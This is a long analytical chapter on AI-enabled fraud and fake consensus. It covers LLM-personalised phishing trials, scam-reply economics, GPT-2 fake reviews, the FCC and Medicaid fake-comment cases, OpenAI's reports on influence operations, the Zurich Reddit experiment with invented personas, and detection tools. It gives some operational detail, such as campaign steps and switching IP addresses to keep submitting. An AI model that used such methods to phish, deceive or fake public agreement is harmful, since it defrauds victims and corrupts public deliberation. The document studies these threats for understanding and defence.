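In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make it cheap to tailor a phishing email to each victim. Early tests looked at whether AI could write a persuasive phishing email at all. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 112 volunteers in four groups. Between 19 and 28% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email, and 30 to 44% clicked the link in one written by GPT-4. For emails that people wrote using a set of rules for deception called the V-Triad, the figure was 69 to 79%. These figures are rough because the groups averaged only 28 people each.

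Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test on more than 7,700 staff of a German university, as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for it, and small language models on the researchers' own hardware turned the top five results into a profile of the person. The models then chose a plausible sender and wrote a suitable message, such as a conference invitation.

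For comparison, a researcher wrote personalized emails to 100 staff, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each email. Other staff received one of two generic emails: a password-reset notice from an earlier training exercise or a survey invitation that GPT-4o wrote.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
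| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalised emails because they divide the clicks on those emails by the number sent. The click rates in the table are all based on the number delivered.

The two generic emails did about equally well, so having AI write a template brought no obvious benefit. Personalisation helped, though probably by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Only staff with information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to six groups of about 100 staff who had information online. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3 to 7.6% and averaged a little under 6%. Compared with that average, AI personalisation raised the click rate by roughly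 three quarters.

Over 12% of staff with short or medium-length profiles clicked on the emails, but only about 6% of those with long profiles did. When the models had longer profiles to work from, they tended to paraphrase the material and go off topic, which left fewer concrete details in the emails.

The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, though this may have mattered little, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested the emails against it. An attacker also gains little from a click until the victim gives up a password or opens a malicious file.

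Each AI-personalised email cost about 3 cents, including the web search and computing, or 29 cents per click. The emails the researcher wrote would have cost about $14 per click at a wage of $30 an hour. But a million AI-personalised emails would cost $30,000, nearly 4,000 times what Storm's pharmacy spam brought in per million. A pill seller would need a sale from roughly every 1,600 emails to cover that cost, and Storm got one from every 12.4 million. Personalisation makes sense for attackers who can earn a lot from one victim, such as those trying to break into a company's network.

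### Answering replies

In many frauds, the email only starts a conversation. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Herley analysed letters from scammers who promise the recipient a share of a fortune and later demand payments to release it. In an online catalogue of such letters, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country, even though many people already associated Nigeria with this fraud. Herley wanted to know why the scammers didn't choose a more believable story.

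His answer starts from the cost of replies. Sending the letters costs almost nothing, but everyone who writes back takes up a scammer's time, and most of them realise at some point that they are dealing with a fraud. Let C be the cost of a conversation that comes to nothing, G the net gain from one that ends in payment, and d the share of repliers who eventually pay. Answering everyone is profitable only if

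d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C/(G + C)

Suppose a failed conversation costs $20 and a successful one brings in $2,000. More than 1 in 101 repliers must then pay. These invented results for two letters show what follows:

| Letter | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $20 per failed conversation | Profit at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 5 | −$9,900 | about $9,900 |
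| Absurd | 100 | 3 | $4,060 | about $5,990 |

The believable letter finds more victims but loses money, because the scammer has to talk to 995 people who never pay. The absurd letter puts most of those people off at the start. Herley concluded that the wording filters out all but the most gullible.

If software conducts the conversations for 10 cents each (last column), the believable letter becomes the better choice, and the scammer can profit even when only 1 replier in 20,000 pays. Automating only the letter would have changed neither result, because the scammer has to write it only once. Cheap conversations would also weaken Herley's suggested defence of wasting scammers' time with fake victims.

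Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which letters succeed. Beginners with little money may copy a familiar format, while a few scammers with better stories earn more. This is a fair criticism of his explanation for the wording, but whatever the letter says, a scammer who must spend time or money on every conversation can hold fewer of them.

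GPT-2 was not ready for use in spam or phishing. Its limit of about 700 words was too short for weeks of correspondence, and even its template messages needed human supervision in November 2019. Solaiman and colleagues had found no code for using it for either purpose, but they thought the need for supervision gave someone a reason to build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk. They compared such an interface to a face-swapping app and a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic, both of which let unskilled people do harm.

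Later models can converse with a scam's targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted with them, following scripts, before handing them to senior colleagues who took the money. The workers dropped unpromising targets early, so the business already depended on the kind of screening Herley described.

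Gressel and colleagues then tested whether software could do the chatting. The 22 participants were told they would exchange messages with two people for a week, but one was a language model. The participants reported more trust in the model, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. Popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because they look like ordinary friendly chat.

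The sample is small, and complying with a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings. But the interviews support the same conclusion. The syndicates already use language models for translation and other tasks, and full automation would spare them the expense of housing, guarding and hiding thousands of workers.

### Fake reviews from GPT-2

Fake reviews avoid most of these difficulties because they are short, need few facts and don't lead to a conversation. In 2019, GPT-2 could write fake reviews better than it could carry out the other misuses in this section. OpenAI had already built a generator of Amazon reviews, but did not report how convincing the reviews were.

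Researchers had produced convincing fake reviews before GPT-2. In *Stay On-Topic* (Juuti, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a system designed for machine translation wrote restaurant reviews that deceived even experienced, technically minded readers. But building such a system took expertise. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) set out to show that someone with little skill could now produce such reviews with free software.

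They used the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had released in February. They fine-tuned it for two weeks on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, and separately for five days on 560,000 Yelp reviews of local businesses. OpenAI hadn't published its training code, but a replacement was available online.

To produce fake reviews, the researchers gave the model a real review as a prompt and had it write 20 new ones. About two thirds had the same sentiment, positive or negative, as the original. A second program, which classified sentiment with 96% accuracy, discarded the rest. The model was less reliable at preserving the content. When the prompt was a complaint about a shirt with a hole in it, the model wrote about a disgusting store with a rude manager. Such a review would still lower a shop's rating, but it wouldn't be much use for targeting a specific product.

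Eighty volunteers, about half of them native English speakers, rated the reviews for fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. On Amazon, the fake reviews scored 3.23 and the real ones 2.95. On Yelp, the fakes scored 3.30 and the real ones 3.49. The volunteers also tried to pick the real review from sets of one real and three fake reviews. They were right 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They saw only the first three sentences of each review, which probably helped the fakes, since GPT-2 had less text in which to drift off topic.

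Software did better than people, but not well enough to use alone. Adelani and colleagues tested three detectors and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of genuine reviews it flags equals the share of fake ones it misses. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector scored 23.5%, and the best combination of detectors scored 22.5%. On a site with 10,000 reviews, 600 of them fake, a detector with a 22.5% error rate would catch 465 fakes but also flag 2,115 genuine reviews, so more than four in five flagged reviews would be genuine.

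These results show that the model OpenAI considered safe to publish could already write usable fake reviews. The remaining obstacle was posting them from convincing accounts. Newer models have only improved the text. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could tell AI-written product reviews from real Amazon ones.

### Fake reviews in practice

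Researchers cannot simply count fake reviews if nobody can reliably identify them. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, instead looked for changes in behaviour when AI improved. They collected 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, and analysed those from 2023 and 2024. They also listed ten dates in those years when OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model.

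Trustpilot marks reviews as verified if they are linked to a confirmed transaction, so fraudsters would find it easier to post unverified ones. Lerman and colleagues therefore compared how the two kinds changed in the week after each date. Anything that affected all customers, such as a holiday, should affect both kinds, while a burst of AI-written fakes should appear mostly in the unverified reviews.

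After the listed dates, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings. The change was modest, and it was strongest for companies with very few or very many reviews. It followed new models rather than price cuts, which makes sense because price was hardly an obstacle by then. At OpenAI's March 2023 rates, a 100-word review cost about 0.03 cents to generate.

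Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI mainly to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may instead remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, leaving the complaints visible. Earlier research they cite found that AI-written reviews were more positive than genuine ones. Some of the change could also come from honest customers who used a new model to help write real complaints. The method identifies a shift after the release of new models, but it can't distinguish fraud from that kind of help.

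Lerman and colleagues make clear that it also can't show what share of reviews are written by machines. The nearest figure comes from Trustpilot, which reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, whether people or machines wrote them. That share has stayed roughly level from year to year, so either AI has not greatly increased the number of fake reviews on the site, or Trustpilot is missing more of them than it used to.

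## How bot accounts could fake public agreement

Astroturfing makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous agreement among many independent people. The word is a pun on "grassroots" support, since AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass. A single operator can fake this agreement with bot accounts, which pose as people but are run by software.

### Why numbers persuade

Agreement is good evidence when people have made up their minds separately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and everyone who looks into it has a 60% chance of getting it right. One endorsement makes the odds 60 to 40 in favour, or 1.5 to 1. Each further independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, so after n of them:

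odds that the claim is true = 1.5ⁿ to 1

Ten independent endorsements raise the odds that the claim is true to about 58 to 1, a probability of over 98%. If one person wrote all ten, they count as a single endorsement, and the probability is only 60%. If that person would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they are not evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. A reader who thinks ten strangers wrote them will still be nearly certain of the claim.

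Officials have another reason to care about numbers. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who study politics at Cornell University, explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that politicians have long used their mail to judge what the public cares about, because a letter takes effort to write. If a thousand people each spend half an hour on a letter, they spend 500 hours in total, and people who spend that time may well vote on the issue. If a program writes the letters, officials receive the same amount of mail even though nobody has spent that time.

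### The steps of a campaign

An operator who wants to fake a crowd has several jobs to do:

1. Get identities. On social media these are accounts, which the operator can register in bulk, buy or steal. A government website may ask for a name and an email or postal address.
2. Make the identities believable. An account with no past and no friends convinces few people, so the operator first has it post about everyday subjects and collect followers.
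3. Write the messages, which should agree with one another without looking alike.
4. Spread out the posting. Comments that arrive at irregular times, from different internet addresses and during the target country's waking hours, look like the work of separate people.
5. Have the accounts support one another with likes, reposts and friendly replies. Platforms tend to show popular posts to more users, so fake support at the start can win a post real readers.

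The last step works much like a link farm. A campaign succeeds when real people start repeating its message, because much of the support is then genuine.

A language model can do the third job and help with the second by writing the everyday posts. In the best-documented case of astroturfing before GPT-2, the operators did the third job badly and put little effort into the fourth.

### The net neutrality comments

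In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC invited public comments and received more than 22 million, a record. New York's attorney general investigated them, and Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

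| Who submitted the fake comments | Number | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign that the broadband industry paid for | over 8.5 million | against |
| One 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | for |
| A group that investigators could not identify | over 1.6 million | for |

The copied wording and bulk submissions were obvious well before the investigation ended. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* covers 21.7 million of the comments. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38%. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived within the same second, including 475,482 at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July.

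Copied wording is weaker evidence of fraud than it looks, though. The most common text, which appeared 2.8 million times, matched a form on an activist website where real supporters could sign it. Pew's researchers pointed out that filing comments in bulk is not inherently wrong. Repeated text shows that the comments have a common author, but the people who signed them may be real and may agree with what they signed.

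HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017) explains how Jeff Kao found a more careful campaign. After he removed exact duplicates, 2,955,182 different texts remained. He then averaged the word vectors in each comment, using a standard set. Word vectors are lists of numbers in which words with similar uses have similar values. Swapping "free-market" for "market-based" barely changes the average, so comments built from one template ended up close together, and software could sort them into groups.

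The largest group of comments against net neutrality contained 1.3 million, almost all of them different. When Kao lined them up, he saw the same sentences with different synonyms, like the spun articles that spammers used to fill websites. According to Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC*, the text had about 20 slots, and if each slot had three possible phrases, the template could produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different comments. Kao thought he could write a program to compose and submit them in "an hour or so".

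Kao estimated that fewer than 800,000 of the comments were truly individual. He read a random 1,000 of these and found three that clearly favoured repeal. People who wrote their own comments almost all opposed repeal, but the fake comments made the public look divided.

Other researchers asked people whether they had commented. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said They Support Ajit Pai's Plan... Were Fake* (2017) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who answered, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal denied submitting the comment, compared with 4% of the supposed supporters of net neutrality. The low figure for net neutrality supporters seems to conflict with the attorney general's finding that more than 9 million comments for net neutrality were fake, but an email survey can only reach real people. It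 could reveal comments submitted under a stranger's name, but not those submitted under invented names.

The campaign against net neutrality used people's names without their permission. The broadband industry's group, Broadband for America, funded companies that were supposed to find people willing to have a comment submitted on their behalf. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign" That Spawned Millions Of Fake Comments*, one advertising firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records dumped online in 2016, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign.

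Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three companies agreed to pay over $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. The total is more than the $4.2 million the industry group had spent on the comments. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

There is also no sign that the comments changed the outcome. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, although the individually written comments overwhelmingly opposed repeal. Internal documents that Arbel quotes describe a more modest aim of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. On that view, the campaign only needed to make the decision easier to defend.

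### What a text generator changes

With a language model, the operator of the 1.3 million comments would not have needed a template. Each comment could have given different reasons in a different order. Kao's method might still have grouped many of them together because they all argued for the same thing, but comments from genuine supporters of a policy also resemble one another. He could be confident that the original comments were fake because their sentences fit the same template, and he would not have had that evidence if a model had written them.

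Better prose would have left the other clues in place. More than half of the comments in Pew's analysis came with a throwaway email address or one that also appeared on other comments. Better prose also would not have stopped half a million comments from arriving in one second. Much detection relies on this kind of data about accounts and timing.

Writing the comments was a small part of the industry campaign, which cost just under 50 cents per comment even though an hour of programming could have produced all the text. Most of that money was presumably meant to pay for finding real people who agreed to take part. The 19-year-old submitted almost as many comments without an industry budget. He could do so because the FCC hardly checked who was commenting. Pew could confirm email verification for only 3% of comments.

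Neither the price of text nor the price of identities limited how many fake comments the FCC received. But the operators had no way to keep researchers from recognising the comments afterwards, and GPT-2 offered one.

### Readers who skim and the argument about trust

In February 2019, days after OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Sarah Constantin went through the published samples. All of them looked normal when she skimmed, but she found contradictions and other errors when she concentrated. In one sample, unicorns have a single horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. In a battle scene in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a sample about reviving President Kennedy, scientists look for his brain tissue in his chest.

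Constantin caught the mistakes in a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, but saw nothing wrong with one on video games, which didn't. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find the flaws even when she asked them to look. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with people who weren't concentrating. These are one reader's observations about samples that OpenAI had picked, but they apply well to fake consensus. Someone who glances down a page of comments to see which side has more support is skimming. Each comment is also only a sentence or two long, which leaves little room for the text to contradict itself.

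Constantin also thought people might benefit by learning to notice when they weren't really reading. They might then treat a paragraph they hadn't followed as one they had never seen, instead of assuming that it made sense and that they were at fault for not following it.

Connor Leahy, a student who had trained his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, based his case for release partly on a hope of this kind. Leahy (2019) made the case that June in an essay titled *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. "Counting consciousness" refers to the habit of judging an idea by how many minds seem to hold it. Internet readers can't see those minds, so they count comments instead, which works only as long as each comment takes a person to write. A program that writes plausible comments makes the count meaningless, even if every comment is harmless in itself.

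Leahy saw the danger of fake people as a reason to publish such a program. He expected machine-written text to spread whatever OpenAI did, and thought that a widely available but still rather weak model could push people to face the problem of misinformation. He didn't expect detection software to solve it, since readers would then have to trust the software's judgement instead of their own. He later decided against publishing, for reasons that had more to do with how researchers should treat one another's safety concerns than with fake people.

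His argument depends on people learning the right lesson from exposure, and there are two reasons to doubt that they would. First, Constantin's acquaintances knew that a machine had written the samples and still missed the errors, so a general warning doesn't enable people to recognize generated text. Second, people who can't recognize it can only protect themselves by trusting everyone less. A legislator who stops believing the mail because some of it may be fake also ignores the real constituents who wrote, which is the harm Leahy was worried about.

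One counterargument is that trust in a count of anonymous comments was already misplaced, as the 18 million fake comments sent to the FCC had shown two years earlier. Institutions can also adapt in ways that individual readers can't, such as by checking identities. An experiment later in 2019 tested whether the American government had adapted.

### A thousand comments about Medicaid

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss describes submitting comments generated by GPT-2 to a real government consultation. Weiss, then a Harvard student, chose one about Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Idaho wanted permission to make some recipients report that they were working, and the federal agency responsible was collecting comments on its website until 2 November.

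He used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and ran it in a free online notebook. To fine-tune it, he downloaded 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar plans in 17 states. He replaced the names of states, cities and governors in the comments with Idaho's, so that the model would write about that state.

The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, or 48%. That is close to OpenAI's rough estimate that about half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable, although Weiss had trained the model specifically on this subject. The comments predicted that people would lose coverage, complained about red tape or told personal stories. One began with the claim that the writer had been a social worker in Idaho for 35 years.

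A short program then opened the website, pasted in a comment, submitted it and waited for a random time, from seconds to minutes, before the next. It ran for just over four days on an old laptop. After 897 comments the site stopped responding to the laptop's internet address, so the program switched to 20 other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the remaining 104. GPT-2 had written 1,001 of the 1,810 comments, or 55%. Weiss estimated that the whole operation would cost less than $100. He had put a hidden label on each comment, and he told the agency about them on the first working day after the consultation closed, so that it could remove them.

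He also tested whether people could pick out the fakes. Of 198 people he recruited online, 108 passed a first round with obviously incoherent examples. Each of them then judged 20 comments and got 49.63% right on average, about the same as chance. They judged 69% of the machine's comments and 67% of the real ones to be human, so they mostly answered "human" whichever kind they were shown. Some real commenters had left in the instruction "[Insert Comment Here]", which made them look like bots.

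The test favoured the machine in some respects. Weiss had thrown out the worse half of its output, the comments were under 500 characters, and people spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. A careful official might do better, but one with thousands of comments to read may not have much more time for each.

The experiment shows that fake comments could be submitted and go undetected. Their influence on a decision would depend on how agencies use comments. Agencies must by law consider relevant comments and respond to significant ones, but they don't have to follow the majority. Courts had already blocked plans like Idaho's in three other states, which Weiss attributes to a failure to consider comments showing that the plans went against Medicaid's purpose. One good objection can therefore have legal weight, and repeating it in different words adds little. Febrizio (2023), writing for a regulatory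 research centre at George Washington University, similarly thought ChatGPT was unlikely to cause new problems, given agencies' existing safeguards.

This reassurance is weak because officials would still have to read the comments. An agency can set aside duplicates and obvious fakes, such as the ten comments on net neutrality submitted under the name of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, but not relevant comments that all differ. If an official needed two minutes for each of the 179,034 comments that Weiss's model wrote, reading them would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. An agency could now have a language model sort them, but it would then be relying on software to decide which citizens to listen to.

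Weiss's recommendations were mostly about checking commenters rather than text. He suggested that the websites use CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles meant to keep programs out, or send a code to each commenter's phone or email. He acknowledged that a determined operator could get around either measure, but both make each extra identity harder to create, and GPT-2 couldn't supply identities.

### Letters to legislators

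A year later, Kreps and Kriner tried the same idea on politicians, using GPT-3, OpenAI's more capable successor to GPT-2. Their student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3 received these as examples and wrote new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, four or five to each.

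The researchers couldn't ask the legislators whether they believed the letters, so they counted replies, assuming that a busy office wouldn't answer one that looked machine-written. The reply rate was only 2 percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters than for the students'. The rates were nearly the same on guns and health care. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though chance could explain that difference, and about 4 points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

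Some letters contained mistakes that revealed they were machine-written. One came from "Rebecca Johnson", who introduced herself as a single father. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, a legislator wrote back politely to ask whether the name was right, adding that some names suit both men and women, and requested a meeting. Kreps and Kriner noted that avoiding such mistakes required a person to check the letters, which defeats the purpose of automating them. They expected better models to make fewer mistakes.

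The students' letters were also fake, because nobody had written them to their own representative out of concern about the issue. The experiment therefore compared two ways of faking letters from constituents and found that the machine did nearly as well as the students. It doesn't show how either kind of letter compares with one from a real constituent who mentions local details, such as a school or a closed factory. Kreps and Kriner advised legislative staff to look for such details.

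A reply also doesn't mean that a legislator will vote the way the email asked, since offices answer many people they disagree with. Gothamist quotes Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a campaign group, who saw the focus on email as a limitation because legislators now spend more time reaching people on social media. Kreps and Kriner were more concerned about what happens once officials notice the fake messages and start to discount all their mail. They recommended opinion polls and more town meetings. Both are harder to flood with invented people, but a poll covers only the questions its designers thought to ask.

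### Campaigns that AI companies have caught

By the mid-2020s, evidence of real campaigns came largely from the companies that sell the models. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can see what users ask for. Its reports on misuse, which it began publishing in early 2024, describe several operations that did what people had feared from GPT-2.

WEKU (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped ten operations over three months in spring 2025, four of them probably from China. In one, which OpenAI named Sneer Review, the operators used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, then posted them on TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. The operations linked to China had a wide range of targets, including a strategy game. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers the same set of cases, includes comment spam that seemed to come from the Philippines.

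OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another case, tracing a group of ChatGPT users to Rybar, a Russian network that posts openly under its own name. The users sometimes asked for a batch of short comments at once, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts with no visible connection to Rybar or, presumably, to one another. To a reader, the comments would have looked like the views of several people who had independently come to agree.

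Later in 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of users who had probably worked from China. In a campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", one group wrote comments claiming that new AI data centres were driving up families' electricity bills, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In August OpenAI described a Russian operation that posted mostly English comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn and promoted an index that flattered Russia. OpenAI judged that the operation was unusually elaborate but had reached relatively small audiences.

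The accounts' activity could still offer clues about the operators when the text did not. In its case study of a campaign it calls "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI shows accounts from two groups quoting the same post by an unconnected user. One account had also shared pictures of the Philippine president that accounts from an older Chinese operation had used. This comparison did not rely on the wording of the comments, and OpenAI did not consider it enough to prove a link between the operations. In its February 2026 overview, the company observed that such operators usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

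OpenAI can only watch people who use its own service, and anyone can now download a model almost as good and run it privately, so these reports may be catching the less careful operators. OpenAI also has an interest in some of the subjects it reports on. It needs enormous data centres, so it benefits if the public associates complaints about them with Chinese bots, although many Americans have their own reasons to worry about their electricity bills. OpenAI did call the debate legitimate, but the case shows how fake accounts can damage the side they pretend to support, because opponents can then dismiss the real people on that side as bots.

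### Comments posted and minds changed

When Brundage and colleagues warned of political bots in 2018, they left open whether such bots changed anyone's opinion. A count of comments can't answer that. For comments that work by being read, the effect is roughly:

people who change their minds = comments posted × readers per comment × share of readers persuaded

A language model lets an operator post an almost unlimited number of comments, but it does little to increase how many people read each one, which depends on followers, friends and the platform's ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator posts 10,000 comments, three people read each one and one reader in 1,000 is persuaded. The campaign would change 30 people's minds. Ten times as many comments would persuade 300, but only if each new comment also found three readers, and people have limited time to read. A huge campaign can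 therefore persuade very few people.

Comments can also have an effect without being read, because people can cite the total as an argument. If the millions of submissions to the FCC had any effect, they had it this way. The effect then depends on how the official or journalist citing the number arrived at it, which they may have done without looking at any of the comments.

The most direct evidence on the last number, the share persuaded, comes from an experiment that many people thought should never have happened. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models write comments there without telling anyone. According to The Decoder, the 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for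 every 13 comments.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the models posed as people with relevant experience, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style. A researcher read every comment before it was posted.

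One delta in 13 comments is far more than the one reader in 1,000 in the example above. But unlike a passing Facebook user, the person who awards a delta has come to the forum prepared to change their mind and has read the comment closely. A delta can also mean that a comment significantly challenged someone's view without reversing it, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The researchers' early analysis covered fewer than half of the posts they had commented on, because they left out those that were no longer on the site. That could skew the results if people were more likely to delete a discussion that had gone badly for them.

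The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised when they told users about it in April 2025, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university stood by its approval of the research but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The users' anger is a small piece of evidence for Leahy's point about counting minds, because they had taken the painful experiences of strangers who did not exist as a reason to reconsider their views.

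The Zurich comments relied on arguments and invented personal histories. Each had to persuade on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten bots that agreed with one another would have persuaded more people than one. Researchers who study influence campaigns have begun to worry about persuasive bots working together in what they call a swarm, a large group of AI-run accounts that remember what they have said, keep up separate personalities, react to real users and adjust their message to whatever gets a response. The Rybar accounts did much less than this, since a person requested each batch of comments and the accounts only had to post it.

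A swarm would automate the slow parts of astroturfing, especially the months of everyday conversation that make an account believable and earn it friends. Each comment would then reach more readers, which automatic text generation alone never achieved. The warnings are forecasts, and a swarm's operator would still have to get thousands of accounts past the platforms and keep them from exposing one another. But this is the change since GPT-2 most likely to matter for fake consensus, because a real user who has chatted with an account for months has little reason to doubt that it belongs to a person.

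## Whether readers and software could recognise machine-written text

Fake comments and reviews work only on people who take them for human writing. Weiss's volunteers did no better than chance at telling machine-written comments of a few sentences from human ones. News stories are longer, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Kreps and Miles McCain, the founder of Politiwatch, tested readers on news stories in 2019, a year before Kreps's experiment with letters to legislators. OpenAI gave them early access to the largest GPT-2, which it did not release until November.

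### What readers believed

Between July and September 2019, Kreps and McCain gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times report, about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized, and had each model continue the story. They kept the three or four most readable of each model's 20 continuations, because they expected a propagandist to do the same. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), they looked for bad grammar, wrong job titles and changes of subject, such as a shift to Easter cakes in one rejected story. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then read either a continuation or the original and said how credible it was.

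Solaiman and colleagues report that about 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. Around 75% found the stories from the 774-million and 1.5-billion models credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. But an August post by OpenAI reports that, in one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the Times. Each version of the story had only 100 to 125 readers, so a gap of several points could be due to chance.

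The hand-picked stories still had obvious flaws. In one from the 355-million model, an ambassador talks about North Korea "conducting legitimate game-show celebrations".

Someone posting in bulk wouldn't have time to pick the best stories, so Kreps and McCain repeated the test in October without that step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model. A short script deleted advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences, but kept every story. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated it from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

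The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of almost 3 out of 4, or "somewhat" credible. The difference between the two largest models could have been due to chance. But 19 readers gave the largest model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

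The gap between models was small partly because readers cared more about whether a story was plausible than whether it was accurate. Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but their stories were only slightly more believable or clear. Some readers noticed errors or missing sources and explained them away. One reader's only reason for believing a story was that it "Sounds like something Trump would let happen." Kreps and McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers could spot dubious grammar and facts and still conclude that a story was authentic.

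These scores measure how much readers believed the story, not whether they recognised it as machine-written. People can doubt a story that a human wrote, and several readers did suspect "fake news", but none of them suggested in their written comments that the story had no human author. The survey hadn't mentioned that possibility, and a website wouldn't either. The October test also included no real article, so it can't show how far 6.91 was below the score for genuine journalism.

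In a separate experiment, Kreps, McCain and Brundage had GPT-2 continue stories about migrants from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. None of the versions changed readers' attitudes to immigration. Some stories carried a warning that they might contain false or AI-generated material. Republicans readily accepted the warning on the Huffington Post story, but the warning on the Fox News story didn't change Democrats' already low opinion of it. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the results. Reading one story is also a weak test of what a long campaign could do.

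### Helping people to see the difference

Readers recognise machine-written text better if software shows them how predictable each word is. The tool in Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush's *GLTR* (2019) runs a text through a language model and colours each word by how highly the model ranked it, given the words before it. Words in the model's top 10 are green, those in the rest of the top 100 are yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 are red, and all others are purple. After "The room was clean and the staff were", the word "friendly" would probably be green and "parallel" purple.

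GPT-2's text is mostly coloured green and yellow, because the usual sampling methods favour likely words. People choose unlikely words more often. In the samples that Gehrmann and colleagues compared, human writers used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machines did. The unicorn story contains no purple words after the prompt.

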